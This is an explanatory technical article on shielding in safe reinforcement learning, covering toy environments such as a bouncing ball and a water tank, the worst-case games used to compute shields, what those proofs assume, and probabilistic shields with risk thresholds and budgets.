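# Toy physical environments for testing safe reinforcement learning and shielding

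## The test systems and what a shield does

A machine's controller repeatedly reads measurements and picks an action, often many times a second. Engineers usually derive the rule for picking actions from equations. In reinforcement learning, a program finds the rule by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a reward or penalty for each result, and gradually favors the actions that worked well. On a physical machine, an error during learning can cause a crash or burst a tank, so research on safe reinforcement learning looks for ways to prevent such errors. One method is the shield, a component that either allows only actions it classifies as safe or replaces an unsafe action with a safe one.

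Researchers often test shields on toy environments, small simulated physical systems with few variables and known equations, such as a bouncing ball, a water tank or a pole on a cart. A shielded controller can do extremely well on such a system, but it is less obvious how much an engineer can infer from that about a real machine. That depends a good deal on whether the result is a proof, a count of simulated failures or a trial on hardware.

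### The bouncing ball

Much of this work uses a ball that a player must keep bouncing. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, give the exact definition. The state of the ball is two numbers, its height $p$ in metres and its velocity $v$ in metres per second, positive when the ball moves up. In the air it obeys the equations of free fall:

$$p' = v, \qquad v' = -9.81$$

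Each run starts with the ball at rest at a random height between 7 and 10 m. When the ball hits the floor, it reverses direction and keeps a fraction of its speed chosen uniformly between 85 and 97%.

Every 0.1 s the player chooses whether to hit the ball. A hit has an effect only if the ball is at least 4 m up. If the ball is rising at speed $v$, the hit sends it down at a random speed between $0.9v + 4$ and $v + 4$, so a ball rising at 5 m/s comes down at 8.5 to 9 m/s. If the ball is falling at 4 m/s or less, the hit sets its downward speed to 4 m/s. If it is falling faster, the hit does nothing. Each attempt adds a cost of 1, whether or not it has an effect, and not hitting adds nothing. The ball counts as dead when it is within 1 cm of the floor and moving at 1 m/s or less, which ends the run and adds a cost of 1,000. Otherwise the run ends after 120 s.

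A bounce that keeps a fraction $\beta$ of the ball's speed keeps $\beta^2$ of its height, so without a hit each peak is between 6 and 28% lower than the one before. A ball dropped from 10 m can peak below 4 m after only three bounces if each loses the most height, or stay above 4 m for fifteen if each loses the least. Once it peaks below 4 m, the player can no longer hit it or save it, although it keeps bouncing for several more seconds and still counts as alive by the definition.

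The borderline case is a ball at the top of an arc that peaks at 4 m. If the player does nothing, the next peak is at most 3.8 m and the ball can no longer be rescued. If the player hits it, the ball reaches the floor at 9.7 m/s instead of 8.9 m/s. A bounce that keeps 97% of that speed lifts it to 4.5 m, but one that keeps 85% lifts it to only 3.5 m. The bounce must keep about 91% to return the ball to 4 m, so the hit rescues it for the moment in slightly under half of all cases. A ball that peaks 1 cm above the 4 m line spends only 0.09 s above it, so it can rise past the line and fall back between two decisions.

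The ball is a hybrid system, meaning that it changes continuously and also jumps. *Statistical Model Checking for Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (David, Larsen and colleagues, 2012) describes such a system as a machine with finitely many modes, each with its own equations for the continuous variables, plus rules for jumping between modes. The jumps cause most of the difficulty in analysis. In *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024), which uses the ball as a case study, the difficulty is locating the instant when the height crosses zero, which is also when a random factor enters. There can be infinitely many such instants in a finite time, because each flight of an unhit ball lasts at most 97% as long as the one before. From 10 m, the flights take under 94 s in total, even if each lasts the full 97%. *Stability Analysis for Stochastic Hybrid Inclusions* (2022) has a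 ball with random bounces as one of its typical examples, and there too every complete solution contains infinitely many jumps. The 1 cm and 1 m/s limits cut off this infinite sequence. They also mean that a player who never hits loses the ball in every 120 s run.

### Learning to play

Adding the player's choices makes the ball a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. How the ball came to be at 6 m and rising doesn't affect what happens next. For most states and actions, the position 0.1 s later is certain, but the outcome is random when the ball bounces off the floor or is hit while rising. A policy, called a strategy in the formal-methods papers, is the rule a controller uses to pick an action in each state. In those papers it can be random, so $\sigma(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking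 action $a$ in state $s$.

The average cost of a policy from a given state satisfies an equation that refers to itself:

$$E(s) = \sum_a \sigma(a \mid s) \int T(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,C(s,a,s') + E(s')\,\bigr]\,ds'$$

Here $T$ is the probability density of the next state $s'$, and $C$ is the cost of the step. $E$ is the cost of the next step plus the cost of the rest of the run, averaged over the policy's choices and the random next state. It is zero once the run has ended. The best policy minimizes $E$ at the start.

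*Teaching Stratego to Play Ball* (Jaeger, Jensen and colleagues, 2019) uses trial-and-error learning although the equations are known. Integral equations of this type are notoriously hard to solve, even for very simple systems, whereas simulating the ball is easy. The method, built into a tool called Uppaal Stratego, starts with the whole plane of heights and velocities as a single region. It keeps a running estimate of the future penalty for each action in each region, and it splits a region in two when the estimates in its halves differ enough. After enough simulated runs, the policy is to take the action with the lower estimate in each region.

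### Why a penalty does not make the ball safe

A penalty of 1,000 for a dead ball is the usual first attempt at safety, and it has some effect. Brorholt and colleagues used Uppaal Stratego to train a policy under this penalty. The policy is close to optimal and needs about 48 hits in a 120 s run, or 4% of its 1,200 decisions. It is still unsafe, because some of its possible runs end with a dead ball.

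A safety property is a set of states in which the system must always remain, for the ball every state except the dead ones. A policy is safe if none of the runs it can produce ever leaves that set. This is a statement about all possible runs, and the cost $E$ is an average over them. Under an average, a penalty works as a price. At 1,000 per death, saving one hit is worth a chance of up to one in a thousand of losing the ball. (Slightly more, in fact, since death ends the run and the remaining hits never fall due.)

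The size of the death penalty limits how often the best policy loses the ball. Suppose each hit adds 1 to a run's total penalty, a death adds 1,000, and some safe policy keeps the ball alive with 60 hits per run. The best policy's average total is then at most 60, so it loses the ball in at most 60/1,000, or 6%, of runs. Raising the death penalty to a million lowers this bound to 0.006%, but no finite penalty brings it to zero. The bound also holds only for the best policy, which a learner that works from samples merely approaches. The largest training budget in the ball experiments of Jaeger and colleagues was 10,000 runs. A policy that loses the ball once in 50,000 runs has about a four in five chance of getting through 10,000 runs without a death, and the learner would then have no evidence that anything was wrong.

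Brorholt and colleagues tried penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 on the ball and on four other systems. Higher penalties led to fewer violations but did not guarantee safety. They point out that a penalty can also spoil the controller's performance on its actual task, leaving the engineer with neither safety nor efficiency.

### What a shield does

A shield enforces safety on every run rather than on average. Formally, it assigns each state a set of allowed actions. In *Uppaal Coshy*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) call such an assignment a shield if every run that picks only allowed actions satisfies the safety property. The learner can then minimize cost using only the allowed actions.

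For the ball, the shield allows both actions over much of the plane of heights and velocities, because the ball has energy to spare or the player will get a later chance to hit it. In a small area it allows only the hit, and in a large area it allows neither action, because neither is sure to keep the ball alive. The states where it allows at least one action form the safe set, from which some policy can keep the system safe under any modelled noise. This set is smaller than the set of states that satisfy the safety property, which is why a shield is needed. A ball that peaks at 3.5 m is still alive but already outside the safe set, so a monitor that intervened only once the ball died would always be too late.

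A shield of this kind depends only on whether a bad outcome is possible, not on how likely it is. For example, hitting the ball at the top of a 4 m arc produces another bounce nearly half the time, so a cost-minimising policy would rightly take the chance. The shield classes that state as unsafe because a bounce that keeps 85% of the speed is possible, so it must steer the ball away from that state several decisions earlier. To find the allowed actions, researchers treat the noise as an opponent in a game and compute the states from which the controller can stay safe whatever the noise does.

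The same planning ahead is easier to follow in a water tank because the arithmetic is simple. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses a 100-litre hot-water tank. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in when the inlet valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in its new position for at least three seconds after each switch to limit wear. Including the time since the last switch in the state turns the valve rule, which depends on past actions, into an ordinary set of forbidden states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second, with no outflow, would add 6 litres and fill the tank. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds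 at least 4 litres.

The tank also shows how the learner and the shield can rely on different information. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way nobody has specified. The learner finds out by trial and error which levels keep energy use low, while the shield needs only the ranges of the flows. Alshiekh and colleagues ask that a shield interfere as little as possible, blocking an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model.

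That last condition matters a great deal for real systems, because the controller has to work only in environments that match the model. If the tank ever departs from its assumed flows, the construction counts the run as a success for the controller. For example, an inlet that delivered 3 litres per second would take a tank from 93 litres to 102 in the three seconds for which the valve must stay open. The tank would overflow, but the proof would still be correct because it assumes a lower flow.

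### Before or after learning

A pre-shield is active during learning. At every step it restricts the learner to the allowed actions, so if the shield is correct, training never produces a dead ball. The learner also doesn't need to learn anything about states that the shield makes unreachable. A post-shield is applied only after training. The learner trains without restrictions and may produce many dead balls in simulation. The shield then monitors the finished policy and replaces each unsafe action with a safe one.

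Pre-shielding and post-shielding are equally safe in operation if they use the same shield, but they differ in safety during training and in performance. Failures during training do no harm in a simulator, so a post-shield is acceptable there, but a controller that learns on the real machine needs a pre-shield. A post-shield can also interrupt a policy's plan halfway. If a policy has learned to let the ball sink low and hit it late, the shield will hit it earlier, and the policy must then continue from states it seldom visited in training. Brorholt and colleagues found that pre-shielded policies performed better.

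Alshiekh and colleagues distinguish preemptive from post-posed shielding by where the shield sits in the loop. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions before it chooses, and a post-posed shield corrects the choice afterward. Either kind can be active during training, although the names may suggest otherwise. When a post-posed shield overrules an action during training, the designer can punish the learner for the unsafe choice or credit that choice with the reward that the replacement earned. Under both rules the final policy may still contain unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

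Bloem and colleagues introduced the term shield in 2015, but the practice of restricting a learner to safe choices also has other origins. The standard Uppaal Stratego workflow, described in *SOS* (2019), already follows the same order as pre-shielding. The user removes the probabilities from the model, keeping only which outcomes are possible. A second tool then computes a safe policy that may allow several actions in each state, and reinforcement learning searches for the optimal policy within those limits.

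### The other systems and where they come from

The table lists six more toy environments that recur in research on safe control. The random walk and cruise control entries use the versions from the 2023 ball paper. The pendulum and quadrotor have no single standard form, so their entries give the common pattern.

| System | State | Actions | Source of noise | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | water level, valve position, time since last switch | open or close the inlet valve | inflow and outflow vary within known ranges | tank overflows or runs dry, or valve switches too soon |
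| Random walk | distance covered, time used | slow and cheap, or fast and expensive | distance and duration of each step vary | time runs out before the finishing line |
| Cruise control | speeds of both cars, gap between them | accelerate, hold speed, decelerate | the car in front does as it pleases | collision |
| Cart-pole | position and velocity of the cart, angle and angular velocity of the pole | push the cart left or right | random starting state | pole tilts too far or cart leaves the track |
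| Pendulum | angle and angular velocity | torque at the pivot | random start, sometimes disturbances | angle or speed leaves a chosen range |
| Quadrotor | position, tilt and their rates of change | thrust of the rotors | gusts or other disturbances | leaves the permitted space or hits something |

Some of these systems are long-standing exercises from control courses, such as balancing a pendulum upright or regulating the level in a tank. The cart-pole is also used in machine learning. notes.lukasl.dev's *CartPole-v1*, a page of personal study notes, credits the learning task to a 1983 paper by Barto, Sutton and Anderson. Today most people encounter it in a free software library, first called Gym and now Gymnasium. Gym's *Cart Pole* page lists the four state variables. According to Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page, all four start at random values between −0.05 and 0.05 in the current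 version, and the run fails when the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. The standard version adds no noise after the random start.

The ball comes from the verification of hybrid systems, where it began as a demonstration and later became a safety test. In the 2012 paper by David and colleagues, the ball was thrown against a wall and an "inexperienced" player swung at it at random moments. The player's swings were only a source of randomness, and the only task was to estimate a probability. After 738 simulated runs, the chance that the ball would be above 4 m after 12 time units was estimated at between 0.44 and 0.55, with 95% confidence. In 2019 Jaeger and colleagues let the player choose when to hit, added a penalty for each hit, and used up to three balls, but they stated that they were not addressing safety directly. The 2023 paper added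 the safety property that the ball must never go dead. The 2025 tool paper by Brorholt and colleagues keeps the same game and represents the dead ball as a separate mode, Stop, which the shield must make unreachable.

Researchers keep returning to these systems for practical reasons. The equations are known, so they can compute the right answer, or at least bound it, and compare a learned controller with it. Runs are easy to simulate, whereas collecting enough data from a real machine may be impossible, which is why Jaeger and colleagues learn from a model. Failures can also be counted, because the definition of a dead ball is unambiguous.

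Each of these conveniences depends on a choice someone made. Brorholt and colleagues argue that it is realistic to assume a model, since engineers can usually derive one from physics and represent uncertainty as randomness. That seems fair for the ball, since nobody needs to know how it will bounce as long as it keeps between 85 and 97% of its speed. But someone chose the 85% limit, and no guarantee computed from the model would cover a ball that occasionally kept only 80%. Failure limits are also choices. A pole that leans 13 degrees on a real cart has not fallen over, and a strong enough motor could still bring it back.

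## Proving a shield safe by solving a worst-case game

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review in Communications of the ACM, describes shielding as a way to make reinforcement learning provably safe. For systems like the ball and the tank, a program solves a finite game in which the noise is the opponent, and a short induction then extends the result to the continuous model. Neither part of the proof involves the learner, so the guarantee holds even if it learns badly.

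### Turning the system into a finite game

The ball has infinitely many states, so no computer can check them one by one. The usual remedy is to divide the plane of heights and velocities into small rectangles of equal size, called grid cells. Each state $s$ lies in exactly one cell, written $[s]$, and the shield treats all states in a cell alike.

The program then records which cells each action can reach. Only the range of the noise matters here. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* replaces the distribution of the next state by its support, the set $\delta(s,a)$ of all next states the model allows after action $a$. A random bounce thus becomes a set of possible speeds. An arrow leads from cell $C$ to cell $C'$ under action $a$ if at least one state in $C$ has at least one possible successor in $C'$:

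$$C \xrightarrow{a} C' \quad\text{if and only if}\quad C' \cap \bigcup_{s \in C} \delta(s,a) \ \text{is not empty}$$

The arrows define a two-player game. In each round, the controller picks an action and the opponent picks the next cell from those that action's arrows lead to. The opponent wins if the system ever reaches a cell that is not wholly inside the safety property $\varphi$, and the controller wins if the game goes on forever. This opponent is stronger than the real noise because it chooses both the noise and, anew in each round, the system's position within the cell.

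To solve the game, the program starts with all cells that lie wholly inside $\varphi$. It deletes every cell in which each action has at least one arrow leading out of the remaining set. A deletion can leave another cell without a safe action, so the program repeats the pass until nothing changes. What remains is the largest set $\mathcal{C}_\varphi$ that satisfies

$$\mathcal{C}_\varphi = \lfloor \varphi \rfloor \cap \{\, C \mid \exists a\ \forall C':\ C \xrightarrow{a} C' \Rightarrow C' \in \mathcal{C}_\varphi \,\}$$

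where $\lfloor \varphi \rfloor$ is the set of cells wholly inside $\varphi$. The definition has to ask for the largest set because the empty set satisfies the equation too. Deletion finds the largest one because it never removes a cell that belongs to a solution: a cell with no safe action relative to the remaining set has none relative to any smaller set either. Every pass except the last removes at least one cell, so the procedure must end.

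The shield then allows every action whose arrows all stay inside the safe cells:

$$\sigma(C) = \{\, a \mid \forall C':\ C \xrightarrow{a} C' \Rightarrow C' \in \mathcal{C}_\varphi \,\}$$

This is the most permissive policy, since any other safe policy on the same cells allows only some of these actions.

### From cells back to states

Brorholt and colleagues use a theorem that a safe policy on the cells gives a safe policy on the states. The controller looks up the cell of the current state and takes any action allowed there, that is, $\sigma(s) = \sigma([s])$. Every run that starts in a safe cell then satisfies the safety property at every decision.

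The proof follows one step of a run. Suppose the state $s$ lies in a safe cell $C$ and the controller takes an allowed action $a$. The real successor $s'$ lies in some cell $C'$, so $C \xrightarrow{a} C'$ by the definition of the arrows. Because the shield allowed $a$, $C'$ is safe. Safe cells lie wholly inside $\varphi$, so $s'$ satisfies the safety property. $C'$ also has at least one allowed action, so the controller can take another step, and the same argument applies to it.

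Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield blocks no more than it must. For any blocked action, they construct an MDP in which every outcome the model allows has a positive probability. In that MDP, the blocked action carries some risk of a violation whatever the learner does later. The real system might be safer, but the model doesn't rule this MDP out. The shield is therefore minimal relative to the model, and a crude model can still make it block many actions.

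### The water tank by hand

The hot-water tank is small enough to solve by hand. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, restate it in whole litres, from 0 (empty) to 100 (full). With the flows also in whole litres, the level changes each second by 0, 1 or 2 litres when the valve is open and by 0 or −1 when it is closed.

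The three-second rule commits the controller to the second of the switch and two more. This gives six valve situations. The valve can be open or closed and free to switch, or it can have one or two forced seconds left after opening or after closing. With 99 permitted levels, the game starts with 594 candidate states. (The version of Alshiekh and colleagues has 602, which is six situations at 100 levels plus one state for violations and one for runs that depart from the model.)

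In the first pass, the program deletes six states. With one or two forced seconds left, a valve that must stay open can overflow the tank from 98 or 99 litres, and a valve that must stay closed can run it dry from 1 litre. The second pass deletes three more states because the tank can go from them to one of the first six. These are 96 and 97 litres with the valve forced open for two more seconds, and 2 litres with it forced closed for two more seconds. The third pass deletes nothing, and 585 states remain.

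The switching limits follow from the three seconds to which each switch commits the controller:

$$\ell + 3 \times 2 \le 99 \;\Rightarrow\; \ell \le 93, \qquad\qquad \ell - 3 \times 1 \ge 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \ell \ge 4$$

So opening the valve is safe up to 93 litres, and closing it is safe from 4 litres upward, as in the original paper. When the valve is free to switch, the complete shield is as follows.

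| Valve now | Level in litres | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|
| closed | 1 | open |
| closed | 2 to 93 | open or stay closed |
| closed | 94 to 99 | stay closed |
| open | 1 to 3 | stay open |
| open | 4 to 97 | close or stay open |
| open | 98 or 99 | close |

The limits also depend on what the controller can do after the three seconds. At 99 litres it can close the valve, and the level cannot rise. At 1 litre it can open the valve, and the level cannot fall, because the smallest inflow exactly equals the largest outflow. If the inlet could deliver as little as 0.9 litres per second, the opponent could drain the tank even with the valve always open, and the program would delete every state. A real tank of that kind might still run for years without trouble, since emptying it from near the top would require low inflow and high outflow to coincide for most of a quarter of an hour.

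The game does not account for how likely each outcome is. In the version of Waga and colleagues, all combinations of flows are equally likely. The shield blocks opening the valve at 94 litres, although this would fill the tank within the three seconds in only 1 case in 64. It also blocks closing the valve at 3 litres, which would empty the tank in 1 case in 8.

### What learning on the tank showed

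Alshiekh and colleagues computed the tank's shield in under a second. They made the heater's energy use depend on the state, with several local minima, so that a learner could settle on a mediocre water level. They ran two standard learning methods, Q-learning and SARSA, each with and without the shield. All four learners reached an optimal policy, but the shielded ones reached it much sooner.

They also found faster learning in their other tests, which included a robot on a grid and a simulated car. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed. Shielded learners have fewer actions to try, which probably explains part of the speed-up. The system and the shield together form another MDP, so a learning method that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges with a shield, as long as the way the shield chooses replacement actions stays fixed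 over time.

A later experiment shows that the shield adds little to the finished controller on this tank. Waga and colleagues trained an unshielded neural-network learner on it 30 times, for 500,000 steps each. On average, 1,884 training episodes per run contained an empty tank, a full tank or a switch that came too soon. Yet when the best controller from each run was tested for 30 episodes, 100% of the 900 episodes were safe, to the nearest percent. That is far too few episodes to reveal a failure that occurs once in 10,000, but an ordinary learner seems to handle this tank well enough by the end of training. The shield mainly prevents accidents during training and provides a guarantee that does not depend on the number of tests.

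### What the proof assumes

The induction has few steps, so it is easy to see which facts about the real system it needs.

**The noise stays within known bounds.** The model must include every disturbance that can occur. Waga and colleagues state formally that the shield guarantees safety if the model abstracts the real system, meaning that any sequence of actions and disturbances possible in the system is also possible in the model and produces the same outputs there. Unbounded noise, such as noise drawn from a normal distribution, would let the opponent move the system from any cell to any other, so the program would find no safe cells.

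If the real system behaves in a way the model rules out, the shield can stop protecting it for more than that one step. Alshiekh and colleagues count every such run as a win for the controller, so, taken literally, their shield allows every action from then on. For example, if 3 litres flowed into a half-full tank in one second, the shield would permanently stop protecting the tank. A shield stored as a table of cells would recover from the same event because it would look up the new level.

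A shield can also fail when an assumption about the environment turns out to be false. In the mine pump example from *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the pump must run when the water is high and must not run when there is methane. The original controller relies on the assumption that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, every action breaks a rule, so the shield has no safe action to allow. The designer can drop one of the rules in advance or let the learner's action through in such states. The paper's method detects the broken assumption, repairs the specification and computes a new shield during operation.

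**The controller knows the state.** The shield looks up the current cell, so a wrong reading can lead it to the wrong list of actions. If a gauge reads 93 litres when the tank holds 94, the shield allows the valve to open, and the tank can fill up. When the maximum error is known, a designer can allow only the actions that are safe at every level consistent with the reading. For an error of up to 1 litre, the shield would allow opening only at readings of 92 or less and closing only at readings of 5 or more.

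The same remedy can fail on other systems. A blurred reading of a pole's position might fit both a cell that allows only a push to the left and a cell that allows only a push to the right, so no action is allowed in both. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, by Carr, Jansen and colleagues, covers systems whose state the controller can observe only in part.

**The system stays safe between decisions.** The successor set $\delta(s,a)$ contains the states one control period later, so the theorem guarantees safety only at the moments when the controller acts. That is enough for the tank, because the level never falls while the valve is open and never rises while it is closed, so it can't cross a limit and return within a one-second control period.

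The ball could die between checks and be outside the dead region again by the next check, 0.1 s later. For example, a ball 1 cm above the floor and rising at 1 m/s counts as dead, but it has enough energy to reach 6 cm. It cannot get back to 4 m, though, where the player could hit it. It loses energy with each bounce, and within about five seconds it is dead at every check. A run that passes every check forever therefore contains no death between checks either.

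An obstacle is different because a vehicle can pass all the way through it. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* includes a satellite that circles a central point at one radian per second and must avoid fixed discs. The controller acts every 0.05 s, and in that time a satellite 2 units from the centre moves 0.1 units. It could pass through an obstacle thinner than that between two checks, and the run would still count as safe under the theorem. With the 1.2 s period from the paper's simpler example, a satellite 1 unit from the centre would move 1.1 units between checks.

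Designers can close this gap by enlarging the obstacles. Every point on the path between two checks is within half the path's length of one of its ends, so a margin of 0.05 units around each disc is enough for a satellite that moves 0.1 units per period. With this margin, the shield also blocks some paths that would have missed the disc.

**The arrows include every real transition.** If the program misses an arrow, the induction fails, because the real next state may lie in a cell that nobody checked. Extra arrows don't make the shield less safe, but they give the opponent more choices, so the shield may block safe actions, which researchers call conservatism. Brorholt and colleagues mostly find the arrows by sampling, which can miss some, so the result is statistical evidence rather than a proof.

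### Why exact arrows are out of reach

In principle, we can determine exactly whether a ball in cell $C$ can be in cell $C'$ after 0.1 s without a hit, because the conditions are polynomial. Either the ball flies freely from one cell to the other, or some bounce time and some fraction between 0.85 and 0.97 take it there. Brorholt and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming at most one bounce per period. This assumption matters little because a ball can bounce twice within 0.1 s only if it leaves the floor at under half a metre per second, and a ball that slow can no longer be saved.

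A general algorithm for questions of this form has existed since the 1940s, but its running time can grow doubly exponentially, roughly like $2^{2^n}$ for $n$ variables. A program would have to answer one such question for every pair of cells and every action. If the equations contain sines and cosines, as a pendulum's do, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly in all cases.

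Reachability is undecidable for hybrid systems in general for another reason. Such a system can imitate any computer program by using a few continuous variables to store numbers and jumps as instructions. Deciding whether the system can reach a given state would then mean deciding whether the program ever reaches a given line, which no algorithm can do for all programs.

Tools that aim for a proof therefore compute a set that is guaranteed to contain all successors but may also contain other states. Brorholt and colleagues tried one such tool, JuliaReach, on the ball. It follows the ball in small time steps and encloses all possible states at each step. With cells 0.01 units wide and steps of 0.001 s, it proved the shield safe. With steps of 0.002 s, the extra states in the enclosures made the ball's starting state look unsafe. With cells 0.02 units wide, it could not prove that any safe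 policy existed, although the ball was the same in each case.

### Coarse cells and many dimensions

Wide cells produce the same effect in the tank if the level varies continuously. With cells 1 litre wide, the game gives the same limits as before, because the flows move the level by at most one or two whole cells per second. With cells 5 litres wide, the opponent can place the level at the bottom edge of its cell each second and let it drop into the next cell. In the game, the tank can then lose three cells, or 15 litres, in three seconds with the valve closed, although the real loss is at most 3 litres. The shield therefore forbids closing the valve below 20 litres instead of 4, and opening it at or above 85 litres instead of 94. With cells 25 litres wide, the program deletes everything and reports that no safe controller exists.

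*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* gives a more extreme example, with no noise and only one action. A point circles the origin, where there is a disc-shaped obstacle, and if it starts outside the disc, it stays outside. On a square grid with cells 1 unit wide, however, every cell contains some state that moves into an unsafe cell, or into a cell that the program has already deleted for that reason, so the program eventually deletes every cell. The opponent wins by joining short pieces of different orbits into a path that no single point could follow. Switching to coordinates that match the circular motion removes the problem.

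Finer cells make the shield less conservative, but the number of cells grows quickly. If each of $d$ state variables has a range of $R$ and the cells have width $w$, the grid needs $(R/w)^d$ cells, so halving the width multiplies the number of cells by $2^d$. In the experiments of Brorholt and colleagues, halving the width increased the ball's grid, which has two variables, fourfold from 0.9 million to 3.6 million cells. The cruise control grid, which has three, grew about eightfold from 190,000 to 1.5 million. A quadrotor has twelve variables, counting its position, its tilt and their rates of change. Dividing each into only ten intervals would give a trillion cells, and they would probably still be far too coarse for any to be safe.

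One way to keep the grid small is to shield only part of the state. A cart-pole has four variables, so dividing each into 30 intervals would give 810,000 cells. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* uses only the pole's angle and angular velocity, because the safety property concerns only the angle, and the cart's position and speed do not enter the pole's equations. A grid of 30 by 30 cells is then enough for a shield, while one of 20 by 20 leaves no safe cells. The proof covers only the pole falling, so the shield does not stop the cart from going more than 2.4 m from its starting point, for which the learner receives a penalty of 1.

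## Guarantees when the noise is unbounded or its probabilities are unknown

The worst-case game has no safe states if the noise is unbounded. Gusts and sensor errors rarely have a strict limit, and engineers often model them with a normal (Gaussian) distribution, which gives arbitrarily large disturbances a positive probability.

The game is correct here, because no controller can be safe forever under such noise. If every step carries at least a probability $p$ of a violation, whatever the controller does, then

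$$P(\text{no violation in } N \text{ steps}) \le (1-p)^N$$

and the right-hand side tends to zero as $N$ grows. The table uses $p = 0.0001$ and a controller that acts ten times a second, like the one for the bouncing ball.

| Steps | Running time | Highest possible probability of no violation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 seconds | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 1 min 40 s | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 36.8% |
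| 100,000 | 2 h 47 min | 0.005% |

To keep the total risk below 1% for one hour, or 36,000 steps, the risk per step has to average less than about 3 in 10 million.

One way to keep using the worst-case game is to truncate the normal distribution and prove the shield safe for all noise within the cutoff. If the noise is a single number per step, it has a 90% chance of exceeding four standard deviations at least once in the hour. The chance is 2% for five standard deviations and 0.007% for six. A cutoff at five therefore gives at least a 98% chance of a safe hour. However, the shield becomes very cautious, because the opponent in the game can produce a five-standard-deviation gust at every step, while the real system meets one about every two days. The alternative is to include probabilities in the definition of safety.

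### Three meanings of "safe"

Suppose a controller can refill a tank through a worn hose or with a pump. The hose leaks 1 litre in 20% of refills. The pump sticks in 1% of refills and then spills 100 litres.

| | Hose | Pump |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a spill | 20% | 1% |
| Average spill | 0.2 litres | 1 litre |
| Largest spill | 1 litre | 100 litres |

Limiting the expected spill to 0.5 litres allows the hose but not the pump. Limiting the probability of a spill to 5% instead reverses this. A worst-case rule that a spill must be impossible excludes both.

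The two probabilistic limits also let a controller choose actions at random, using the pump for up to 37.5% of refills under the cost limit or the hose for up to 21% under the probability limit. Choosing at random doesn't help under a worst-case rule, because an action with a small chance of being chosen is still possible.

A limit on expected cost suits harm that adds up, such as wear or wasted water, while a limit on the probability of a violation suits failures that end the run, such as a crash. The two limits are equivalent if a violation has a cost of 1 and can happen only once per run, because the expected cost then equals the probability of a violation.

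### A risk threshold for each action

A probabilistic shield compares the risk of each action with a threshold. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) used probabilistic model checking, which computes the probabilities of events in an MDP, to limit risk during learning. Jansen and colleagues described shields of this kind in 2020. Let $V_{\min}(s)$ be the lowest probability of ever reaching a bad state from $s$ that any policy can achieve, and let $Q_{\min}(s,a)$ be the same probability if the controller first takes action $a$. In the form given by Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, the shield allows $a$ if

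$$\delta \cdot Q_{\min}(s,a) \le V_{\min}(s)$$

for a chosen $\delta$ between 0 and 1. With $\delta = 0.5$, an action may at most double the unavoidable risk. If the unavoidable risk is zero, this rule blocks every action with any risk at all, just as a worst-case shield does. If it is 40%, the rule allows actions with a risk of 80%. Under Gaussian noise with a minimum risk at every step, a violation is certain in the long run, so $V_{\min}$ is 1 everywhere and the rule allows everything.

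A finite look-ahead avoids that last problem. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, allow an action if some policy can then stay safe for the next $h$ steps with high enough probability:

$$P_h(s,a) \ge 1 - \theta$$

Here $P_h(s,a)$ is the highest achievable probability of $h$ safe steps after taking $a$ in $s$. If no action passes, the shield allows the safest action and any within a small margin of it.

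The choice of look-ahead $h$ can greatly affect both safety and reward. In Crossroads, one of the test environments, the learner chooses between two roads that each take 100 steps. One is safe, and the other gives more reward but carries a risk of slipping. With $\theta = 5\%$ and a look-ahead of up to 75 steps, the final policy violated the safety property in 40.1% of episodes, the same as without a shield. With 100 steps or more, the figure was 0.0%, and the average reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. In another environment, where the learner visits checkpoints near a gravity well, raising the look-ahead from 6 to 200 steps cut the violation probability from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the reward dropped from 24.61 to 1.24. The violation probabilities are reliable for the final policies because they were computed with a model checker instead of estimated by counting failures in test runs.

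Even a long look-ahead doesn't limit the risk of a whole run, because the shield doesn't account for risks the controller has already taken. In a three-step example from Heck and colleagues, the last step carries an unavoidable 10% risk of failure. In each of the first two, the controller can choose a safe action or one that adds a 10% chance of failure. At either step, taking one risky action raises the risk from that step onward from 10% to 19%, so a shield with $\delta = 0.5$ allows it both times. A policy that takes both risky actions fails in 27.1% of runs. If the limit for the whole run were 20%, the second risky action would be acceptable only if the controller had not taken the first.

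### Carrying a risk budget along the run

A violation budget records how much risk the controller may still take. ProSh, an algorithm from Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, adds this budget to the state as a number $x$, measured in expected future cost. At each step, the policy assigns a budget $y_a$ to every action $a$ it might take, and the shield requires

$$x \ge \gamma \sum_a \pi(a \mid s,x)\, y_a, \qquad y_a \ge Q_b(s,a)$$

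where $\pi(a \mid s,x)$ is the probability of choosing $a$, $Q_b(s,a)$ is an estimate of the lowest expected cost the controller can achieve after $a$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives later costs less weight. The average budget after the choice must therefore fit within the current one. If the policy's proposal exceeds it, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost until the inequality holds.

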